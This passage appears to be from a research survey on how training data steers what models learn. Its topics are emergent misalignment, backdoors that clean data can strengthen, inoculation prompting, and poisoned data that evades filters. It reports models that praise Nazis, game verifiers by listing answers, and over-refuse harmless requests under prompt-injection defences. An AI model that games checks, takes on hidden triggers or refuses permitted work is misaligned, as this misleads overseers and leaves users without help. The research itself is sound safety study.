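Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service exchanges in which a customer called Michael always asks for a refund and always gets a rude reply. The refund request is the task, the name is the cue and the rudeness is the behaviour. At least four rules fit these exchanges equally well: be rude about refunds, be rude to Michael, be rude only when Michael asks for a refund, or be rude to everyone. The rules differ only on messages outside the training data, such as a refund request from Alice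 or a question from Michael about opening hours. Whether the model is rude in those cases depends on its own bias, including differences in feature strength.

Further examples can help decide between the rules. If the company adds polite replies to Alice's refund requests, only the two rules that mention Michael still fit. If it instead adds polite replies to Michael's other questions, only the two that mention refunds still fit. Each addition changes what the model can learn from the rude replies, even though those replies stay the same.

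### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The rule "be rude to everyone" has a real counterpart in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of misconduct makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

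The original experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. The teaching version is more informative because its answers are identical to those in the original insecure-code data. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a class, and that training on these examples therefore did not push the model towards malice.

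Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that the training draws on a concept of bad character the model already has.

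Researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If a network already represents "this assistant is malicious" as a single feature, that may be easier to learn than the more specific rule "write insecure code in Python tasks and behave well otherwise".

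Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that the model's character does not change as a whole. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 chat prompts was to the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the best result.

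Their experiment on format is more direct evidence. Rewriting training examples without changing the content, for instance by turning medical advice into the output of a Python function, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. So the misconduct becomes tied partly to the format of the examples. Both accounts may be partly right, since a toxic persona could be more active in contexts that resemble the training data.

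Even the length of the answers can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but a difference in response length explained most of the effect. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then realign them.

### Old bird names and biographical facts

Training data can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects without showing any misconduct. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues published experiments on what they call weird generalisation. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model began to answer questions on other subjects as though it were living in the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in openly published models.

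The bird names fit both a narrow rule about birds and a broad rule about the date. A model trained on a lot of 19th-century text already has a concept that covers the old names, along with the period's technology, politics and manners.

In the second experiment, 90 questions and answers gave harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each question asked for the answer in an unusual format, between a start tag and an end tag. The dataset also contained 3,000 ordinary examples without the format. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. However, Dubiński and colleagues report that when a question used the format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. No training example contained the name, so a filter that checked the examples one at a time would have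 found little to flag.

Training on the 90 examples alone also produced the persona, but it then appeared without the format as well. The 3,000 ordinary examples evidently taught the model to adopt the persona only with the format.

A similar side effect occurred in a commercial product. Ye and colleagues mention that after Claude Opus 4.7 was released, a dataset for teaching it business skills was found to have made it less honest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the next version's training.

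### Benign data as a boundary

Developers have proposed mixing in good data to cure emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues show that such results can depend on the test questions. They fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than bored on a road trip.

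They found a larger gap with insecure code. They mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the same general questions in two ways, once plainly and once with an instruction to put the answer in a Python template:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, Python template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

They call this conditional misalignment. The helpful conversations contradicted the rule "be malicious to everyone" but not the rule "be malicious in coding contexts", because none of them looked like coding tasks. Helpful conversations also reduced misalignment when used in a second round of training. After 10,000 of them, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers in the template were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template.

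The teaching control from the original experiment also had a hidden condition. GPT-4.1 models trained on it behaved well on plain questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing material for a class. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

### Inoculation prompting

If training ties a behaviour to whatever in the data best explains it, developers can supply a harmless explanation. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

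Two groups published the method in October 2025, under the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give the simplest demonstration in their *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote the answers to a set of mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, so the two traits always occurred together. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 showed both traits in ordinary conversation. When the researchers kept the same answers but put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

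Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the training text is to the model. Suppose a model has a 1% probability of starting its answer with a particular Spanish word, and a 90% probability when instructed to speak Spanish. The instruction lowers the loss on that word from 4.6 to 0.1. Training pushes the word's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1, which leaves little pressure to change the model's general habits.

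Several results support this explanation. An instruction that resembled the right one but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. An instruction that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation after this training, but not before. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually worked better the more strongly they brought out the behaviour before training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. Wording can still matter unpredictably. In one of their experiments, an instruction became much less effective when "behave" was replaced with "respond".

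Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment. They placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. This greatly reduced misalignment in other contexts, though the models still wrote insecure code.

The behaviour often still appears when the prompt includes the instruction used for inoculation. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Without inoculation, 54.0% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When training included the "malicious, evil" sentence, 11.3% were misaligned in tests without the sentence and 53.4% in tests with it. At a higher learning rate, including the sentence in training gave no such protection.

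After inoculation, a behaviour can return even when the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when the models were tested without an instruction. With the original instruction, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, an instruction that has the opposite meaning but shares most of its words with the original.

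Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* recommends adding the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted behaviour, and reports less misalignment in other contexts than when every example has it. When sorting the examples, missing a bad one is worse than adding the instruction to a good one, because even a few bad examples without the instruction can push the model towards misbehaving generally. Adding it to a good example does little harm, and can even weaken the link between the instruction and misbehaviour. But if the sorting is correct, the instruction accompanies every bad example and no good one, which makes it a very reliable cue for misbehaviour.

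### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues tested such datasets by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the criterion for judging its work instead of doing the task properly. Each of these examples came with an inoculation prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Every training set had 970 examples.

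After training on reward hacking alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the inoculation prompt, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When only 20% of the examples were reward hacking (194 instead of 970), the rate was 15.7%. That model's rate was only 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, so a developer who tested it that way would have missed the misalignment. Clarke and colleagues averaged three runs for each setting and used each run's worst point, which probably inflates all the rates for trained models somewhat.

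The effect was much larger in their other experiments. In one, on subliminal learning, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael, and the original model wrote clean lists for other users. Another used the old bird names, again with requests from Michael, and paired them with names from Audubon's book that are still in use. A third used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The bad examples were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, and the experiment tested whether the patch would also make the network label other digits as 7.

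| Behaviour | Cue | Bad examples without clean contrast | With clean contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | inoculation prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Answers in German | the name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | the name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Other digits read as 7 | white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Longer training does not explain the German result. The model still never answered in German when it trained on only the German-speaking teacher's 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required. Training on twenty times as many of the teacher's lists, without clean ones, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from that teacher, and was zero when none or all of them did.

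The clean data has to resemble the bad data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the model stopped answering in German. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions raised misalignment only to 9.7%, and school mathematics problems left it at 6.0%. The cue is necessary too. Removing the names from all the number lists reduced the rate of German answers to zero in nine settings, some of which had reached over 90% with the names.

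### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting a straight-line formula that penalises large coefficients. The penalty stands for the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model. The formula predicts how much of the behaviour an example shows:

behaviour = w₁ × task feature + w₂ × cue feature

A network represents a whole task, with its type of request and form of answer, more strongly than it represents a single name. Suppose the task feature has strength 3 and the cue has strength 1. Every bad example contains both and shows the full behaviour, so a perfect fit needs

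3w₁ + w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Using only the cue requires w₂ = 1, which gives a sum of squared weights of 1, while using only the task requires w₁ = 1/3, which gives a sum of about 0.11. The smallest possible sum is 0.1, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The task then contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the behaviour and the cue contributes 0.1. In a test conversation that mentions Michael but contains no number lists, the task feature is absent, so a tenth of the behaviour appears.

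Clean examples contain the task without the cue and show none of the behaviour, which adds a second equation:

3w₁ = 0

Now w₁ must be 0 and w₂ must be 1, and the cue gets all the credit. These figures assume that the penalty is too small to spoil the fit. For a larger penalty λ, the formula that Clarke and colleagues derive gives the share credited to the cue. With these two strengths, and clean examples of exactly the same kind as the bad ones, it is

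share = 1 / (1 + λ/n_bad + λ/(λ/9 + n_clean))

where n_bad and n_clean are the numbers of examples. As λ approaches zero, the share approaches 0.1 without clean data and 1 with it, in agreement with the two equations. With λ = 100 and 1,000 bad examples, the change is gradual:

| Clean examples | Share credited to the cue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 |

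The formula also implies a minimum number of bad examples. With 10 of them, the share could never exceed 0.09, however much clean data the developer added. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of the teacher's lists to learn the behaviour.

Measurements inside the network fit this account. Clarke and colleagues recorded how an instruction to answer in German changes the original model's activity, then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activity of two students in the same direction. In the student trained only on the German-speaking teacher's lists, the movement was small, at 100 units with Michael's name and 51 without it. In the student trained on the mixture, it was 600 units with Michael's name, while activity for other names moved almost at right angles to the German direction.

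The regression leaves much unexplained. The formula predicts that bad examples alone never tie the behaviour to the cue, but Google's Gemma 3 learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 of the teacher's lists without any clean ones. When the clean data matches the bad data exactly, the formula also predicts the strongest effect at an even mixture, but the measured peak was at 30%. The position of that peak varied between repetitions. The formula also leaves out the training algorithm, which affects the result. Gemma never answered in German when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

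### The same examples in different datasets

Many descriptions of poisoned data treat harm as a property of each example, as if a dataset were safe once somebody had removed the harmful ones. The experiments with financial advice show why this is a mistake. The table gives misalignment rates for Qwen3-8B after training on 1,500 examples of risky advice, compared with 4.8% for the original model:

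| Prompt on the risky examples | General clean examples | Misaligned with that prompt | Misaligned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | none | – | 19–25% |
| ordinary | 30,000 | – | 3–6% |
| "malicious, evil" | 30,000 | 49–54% | 3–5% |

The risky advice therefore made the model broadly misaligned, had almost no effect or created a backdoor, depending on the prompts and the other data. Even a meaningless tag can serve as the cue. When 6,000 risky examples carried one, misalignment rates were 39–44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. Here the clean data confined to tagged prompts a behaviour that the model would have learned anyway, and Clarke and colleagues found no case in which clean data created the misalignment. Syla and Li make the broader point that a dataset's effect also depends on the training procedure and on what the model has already learned.

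This matters for developers who combine data from several sources. Suppose a company trains a new model on the outputs of several specialised ones, and the specialist in tax law has an unwanted trait. A trial run on the tax data alone might not reveal the trait. In the full mixture, the other specialists' answers provide the contrast, so the new model could learn to show the trait only when asked about tax. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility but haven't tested it.

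It is unclear how often clean data has this effect outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues used the digit classifier and two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they constructed the bad data themselves. Nearly all the fine-tuning used LoRA. When they retrained all of Gemma's parameters, it learned to answer Michael in German but later stopped in six of nine runs. They did not test pretraining or full retraining of larger models. More clean data can also weaken a backdoor, as it did in the German experiment once the bad examples became so rare that most training steps included none.

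## Reliability outside the training distribution

Developers usually test a model on examples it hasn't trained on. This catches a model that has memorised its training data, but it misses most of the problems described so far, because the test examples normally contain the same false regularities.

### What an ordinary test measures

A classifier that labels restaurant reviews positive if they mention the ambience, and negative if they don't, is right exactly as often as reviews fit that pattern. If every negative review mentioned the ambience and no positive review did, the classifier would always be wrong.

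Most models would rely on the cue only partly. Suppose a model goes by the cue on a share λ of the reviews and reads the others properly, which gives it the right answer 90% of the time. If the cue and the label agree on a share a of the test reviews, then

accuracy = λ × a + (1 − λ) × 0.9

| Reviews judged by the cue (λ) | Filtered reviews (a = 100%) | No connection (a = 50%) | Reversed (a = 0%) |
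|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| half | 95% | 70% | 45% |
| all | 100% | 50% | 0% |

A developer who tests on held-out filtered reviews sees only the a = 100% column, where the model that never processes a review properly scores highest. Testing on more reviews from the same source would only make that score more precise.

The developer cannot measure λ directly because the selector has deleted every review on which the cue and the label disagree. With some of these counterexamples, the developer could compare accuracy on the two kinds of review. Accuracy is λ + (1 − λ) × 0.9 where the cue and the label agree and (1 − λ) × 0.9 where they disagree, so the difference is λ.

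### Accidental and chosen failures

In ordinary use, conditions change without regard to a model's weaknesses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The network would do worse in a clinic where doctors hadn't marked the lesions, but nobody would have chosen which patients it failed. Its developers could get a reasonable idea of how much accuracy it usually loses by trying it in several clinics.

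When training data is strategically selected, high average accuracy can hide the most important errors. Suppose a classifier looks only for ambience, and this cue disagrees with the label on only 4% of future reviews. The classifier is then 96% accurate, which would satisfy most customers. But suppose the selector owns a restaurant with beautiful rooms and terrible food, and most of that 4% are complaints about it. The classifier labels nearly all of these complaints positive, and the selector chose ambience as the cue to get this result.

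A backdoor is a more extreme case, since benchmark scores stay the same as long as no benchmark question contains the trigger. Tests on naturally different data are also less reassuring here, because they sample the changes that tend to happen, while a selector needs only one change that the developer didn't test. The theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns agents that do well under every change in a large set, which is far more than a practical test can establish.

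The selector can't be sure of success either, because the same data can produce models that behave quite differently.

### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on ordinary tests. They distinguish the resulting failures from structural ones, such as the ink marks. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the photograph, so the best predictor on the training data has to use it, and every network that fits the data well would have the same fault. In an underspecified case, a sound model would score just as well as a faulty one, and something arbitrary determines which one the developer gets, such as the random seed used to set a network's initial parameters. The fully filtered reviews are underspecified because a review's content predicts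 its score just as well as the mention of ambience does.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which shared words suggest entailment. Accuracy on the ordinary test questions ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs from HANS that swap subject and object, where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

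D'Amour and colleagues extended this experiment to pretraining. They took five versions of BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuned each 20 times. Accuracy on ordinary test data again stayed within about one percentage point, while results on HANS and similar stress tests varied widely. Some of the variation came from pretraining, so one version can be more prone to a shortcut than another even before fine-tuning.

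Choosing the model with the best ordinary score would hardly have helped, because ordinary scores had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS. Their highest correlation with any stress test was 0.43, for misspelt text. The stress tests mostly correlated weakly with one another as well, so a model that copes with irrelevant negation may still fail when words overlap. On a test of social stereotypes, the five versions of BERT differed more from one another than the top six models on the public leaderboard did, even though those six had different sizes, designs and training data.

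These models are small by current standards, and the experiment is hard to repeat on commercial ones because it takes many training runs. It still implies that a stress test result applies only to the model tested, so a developer who retrains with the same data and code has to test again.

### Questions that leave the answer open

A question can also be underspecified, meaning that nothing in it determines the answer. A sentence about someone who was a teenager in 1953 gives no clue to the person's gender, yet the pronouns that BERT and RoBERTa predicted varied with the year. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2024) uses a simulation to show when selection bias produces such correlations. Selection has little effect on the relationship between input and label when the input contains a real cause of the label, but it accounts for nearly all of their correlation when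 the input contains none.

The bias is therefore present in both cases, but a model relies on it only when it has no stronger evidence. For example, a review classifier might judge enthusiastic and furious reviews by their content and use the mention of ambience only to classify lukewarm ones. A benchmark made of questions with clear answers can miss this bias completely.

McMilin tested models from BERT to GPT-3.5, which differed in size by a factor of more than a thousand. Size had relatively little effect on the link between gender and date. Fine-tuning on instructions and training on human preferences seemed to matter more.

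### Shortcuts from defence training

Training meant to make a model safer can also teach it shortcuts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in web pages, emails or files that an AI agent reads. Developers defend against this by fine-tuning the model on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. If the attacks appear in the same position or use similar words, the model can learn to recognise those features instead of the malicious intent.

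Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested the position cue by putting two harmless questions into one prompt. They used two open models, with and without two published defences called StruQ and SecAlign. These are the results for general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
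| Llama 3 | none | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | none | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In the attack data, the injected instruction tends to come late in the prompt. An additional request also resembles an injection, so some refusals of such requests may be close to what the designers of the defences intended, but they are still mistakes when the user wants both requests answered.

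The headline figure, that a single suspicious word raises false refusals by up to 50%, overstates the evidence on keywords. The figure comes from separate programs that screen prompts before the model sees them, and compares two different collections of harmless text. When Li and colleagues removed the suspicious words from the same texts, refusals by five such programs fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four fine-tuned models refused harmless text containing such words 5 to 12 points more often than the undefended models did, and the fourth refused none of it.

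In March 2026, Li and Zhao, in *The Autonomy Tax*, examined the same defences in agents. They collected 289 attacks designed to get past keyword matching and 61 harmless technical texts with words that sound like an attack, such as advice to "override timeout settings". For Llama 3, the defences made both kinds of error more common:

| Defence | Attacks missed | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|
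| none | 17% | 0% |
| StruQ | 63% | 71% |
| SecAlign | 73% | 25% |

Mistral refused 36% of the harmless texts with SecAlign, up from none. It missed 87% of the attacks without a defence, and adding SecAlign made little difference to how many it detected.

Li and Zhao chose texts on which a keyword rule would fail, so these error rates don't represent ordinary use. But an attacker can choose texts the same way, by leaving the keywords out of an attack or adding them to a harmless document that the agent should use.

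Li and Zhao also gave the agents 97 harmless tasks, such as office work, banking and travel. The models with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step on 46–77% of them, before reading any outside text, compared with 2–3% for the undefended models. Li and Zhao attribute this to shortcuts as well, which is less convincing. With StruQ, most of the failures were commands in an invalid format, so the fine-tuning may simply have damaged the model's ability to use tools. Many of the failures were also recoverable. Llama 3 with StruQ failed its first step on 77% of the tasks but still completed 80%, against 87% without the defence. But Mistral with SecAlign completed only 1%, against 51% without the defence.

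A newer defence from Meta left the completion rate at 86%, so the damage isn't inevitable. Li and Zhao also report that this defence refused only 0.2% of harmless texts, but that figure can't come from the same 61 texts, because one refusal in 61 would be 1.6%.

### When a model acts on its own predictions

When a model acts or writes at length, its own choices become part of the text it predicts from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong even if the model has fitted its training data perfectly.

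Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not that the expert knew. In these records, whoever opens box 1 finds the prize, and so does whoever opens box 2. A model that imitates the expert has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. The true chance is one half:

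- P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1
- P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5

The prize's location is a hidden confounder, just as the weather was for the ice cream seller. Ortega and colleagues call the model's error a self-delusion. They locate it in a single factor of the formula for updating beliefs. After watching someone choose a box and seeing the result, an observer should calculate

P(location | choice, result) ∝ P(location) × P(choice | location) × P(result | location, choice)

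where ∝ means "is proportional to". For the model's own choice, the middle factor has to go, because the location had no influence on what the model picked. A model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

The same thing can happen with sentences. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics based on a test that the clinic's notes don't mention. A model that drafts notes might happen to write that the patient needs antibiotics, then continue as though a test had confirmed an infection.

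Delusions don't arise when the model can see everything the expert knew, and a long, detailed context often comes close to providing that. The right inference also depends on the causal order. If the organisers put the prize into whichever box somebody picked, the model would be right to feel certain that its box held the prize, but the records would look the same. Training on the results of the model's own choices would distinguish the two cases, because an imitator that kept finding frogs would learn that its picks don't predict where the prize is.

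Models that reason in writing rely partly on what they have already written. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested 25 models that tracked boxes through a series of swaps and wrote down the positions after each one. When the researchers altered a written step, larger models were more likely to continue from the altered version. Following one's own record is sensible in such a task, but it lets an early error carry through to the answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found that larger models were much better at withstanding mistakes inserted into arithmetic, with robustness on a scale from 0 to 1 rising from about 0.42 for the smallest models to between 0.8 and 0.9 above 500 billion parameters. The results may differ because a model can easily recheck a sum, whereas the latest line is the most convenient record of a long series of swaps.

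A model's output can also change the world it describes. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose 90 people would visit a restaurant on a given evening, but a website publishes a forecast, and each predicted diner puts off half a person:

actual diners = 90 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecast of 90 would have been correct before the website existed, but publishing it brings only 45 people. If the website retrains on that result and predicts 45, about 68 people come. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 60, the only forecast that comes true. If people react more strongly, so that each predicted diner puts off 1.2 people, the forecast never settles. A forecast of 40 brings 42 people, a forecast of 42 brings 39.6, and the swings keep getting wider.

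Other predictions are self-fulfilling, which is a particular problem for tests. If the website used the classifier that falsely links ambience to praise, it might promote restaurants whose reviews mention ambience. People who care about décor would go there, enjoy it and write happy reviews. The link would then hold in recent reviews, and a test on them would confirm it, but it would disappear again if the website stopped promoting those restaurants.

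### Size, reasoning and reinforcement learning

Many of these experiments used small or old models, and the evidence on whether larger models rely less on shortcuts is mixed. Llama 2 was less affected by the filtered reviews than the much smaller DistilBERT, but size made little difference to the link between gender and date. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) shows in tiny networks that capacity can reverse the effect of making a shortcut more reliable. The networks had to decide whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even, and could often get this right by checking only the largest number. Among two-layer networks, 77% learned the real rule when the shortcut worked on 90% of the training examples, and none did when it worked on 50%. Single-layer networks showed the opposite trend and kept relying on the shortcut.

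Theory gives some reason to expect written reasoning to help on unfamiliar problems. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) prove in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* that if a model has learned the individual steps of a task, its error on an unfamiliar combination of them is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of its errors on the steps. But if the distribution of the steps differs from training, this upper bound becomes looser with every step. Written reasoning can therefore help a model combine reliable steps to solve new problems, but it doesn't correct a step that depends on a shortcut.

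Experiments mostly find that it gives little protection:

- *Irrelevant text.* *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading passage to economics exam tasks and tested 38 models. Those that reason by default lost as much accuracy as those that can't, although reasoning raised accuracy overall.
- *Human-like biases.* *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar ones that don't reason, and found no reliable difference on 30 items.
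- *Phrases that sound thoughtful.* *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that standard models resisted cues such as "wait, let me think" about 10% better than reasoning models of similar size.
- *Broken patterns.* *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) is more favourable. When models turned images into code, longer reasoning went with less bias towards continuing a repeated pattern. Even so, models often described the exception correctly and then overrode their own observation.

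Longer reasoning can also lead a model to rely on a worse predictor. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. The longer Claude Opus 4 reasoned, the less its predictions followed study time and the more they followed sleep and stress. Results differed between models, and several showed no clear trend. Adding 8 or 16 example students with their grades to the prompt largely fixed the problem, which suggests that the models were guessing because they lacked data.

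The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what earns the reward. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models just listed the eastbound trains, which passes a checker that tests only whether each train is labelled correctly. To catch this, they renamed the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule. They found such lists in GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which had trained on automatically checked answers, but none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

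This comparison alone can't show that the training was responsible, because the models differ in many ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model. The copy trained with the lax checker increasingly passed without finding a rule, while the copy whose checker also renamed the trains did not. All of this evidence comes from one kind of puzzle and concerns a gap in the checker rather than a correlation in the data.

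In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on factual questions, which call for a web search, and mathematics problems, which call for a programming tool. They planted a correlation by adding an irrelevant tag, which looked like a label from a web index, to every factual question. When they put the tag on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% against 84.4%), so a test that scores only final answers would have missed the change in tool use.

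The agent picked up the habit only for the search tool, which it had learned to use well. Tags that suggested programming had little effect, even on factual questions. Penalising unnecessary tool calls during training removed the habit almost entirely. Weakening the correlation also worked for another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer. When 80% of the training examples with this cue were factual questions, the cue still raised needless searches by 8 to 12 percentage points, but at 70% it had no effect. Yang and colleagues trained only one model per setting. BERT's results varied considerably between seeds, so repeated runs may not show such a sharp threshold.

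## Defences: inspecting data and training for stable features

Yang and colleagues could weaken the link between the tag and the search tool because they had planted it themselves. A developer who receives data from elsewhere has to find such links first, or use a training method that discourages the model from relying on them.

### Filtering by correlation

The z-score filter by He and colleagues, which finds words that appear unusually often with one label, works very well against inserted text. A second version counts grammatical structures, to catch attacks that rephrase a text to fit a fixed template. The table gives the attack success rate before and after they ran both filters, and the rate for a model trained only on clean data. The clean model's rate is above zero because it misclassifies some of the altered texts.

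| Dataset and trigger | No filter | Both filters | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, rare words | 100.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Film reviews, inserted sentence | 100.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Film reviews, grammar | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| News, rare words | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| News, inserted sentence | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| News, grammar | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

A filter that catches most of the poisoned examples may still not stop the attack. In the last row, the filters caught about 93% of the 21,600 poisoned examples, but the remaining 1,550 or so were enough for the attack to work almost every time. The filters also removed 32% of the clean examples.

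The method works if the developer thought of counting the kind of feature used as the trigger and has a label to count it against. He et al. expect defenders to keep adding features as attackers invent new triggers. They also assume that the pretrained model has no backdoor, since filtering the fine-tuning data can't remove one that is already there.

Counting fails when the signal is spread thinly over many features. Suppose a word normally appears in 1% of 52,000 answers, and an attacker raises this to 1.05%. The word then appears in 546 answers instead of 520, a z-score of about 1.1. Roughly one harmless word in eight would score that high by chance. No threshold can separate the affected words from the harmless ones, yet thousands of these small shifts can together have a strong effect on the model, as they do in logit-linear selection.

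### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of this kind from ordinary questions and answers. They told a teacher model to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it give very short answers to the requests in Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. Then they deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the target. They also had GPT-5.1-mini rate each answer three times, guided by a description of the attack, and deleted any answer in which it found even slight favour towards the target. The remaining data looked like examples for teaching a model to be brief. For example, the answer to a question about what an API is was "A software intermediary."

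Students trained on these answers were asked 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...". Training on number lists rarely transfers a trait between unrelated models, but here the preference transferred from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows how often the students named the target. For the first column of results, the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data. For the second, GPT-5.1-mini filtered the data again, knowing the target and the method. For the third, it paraphrased every answer.

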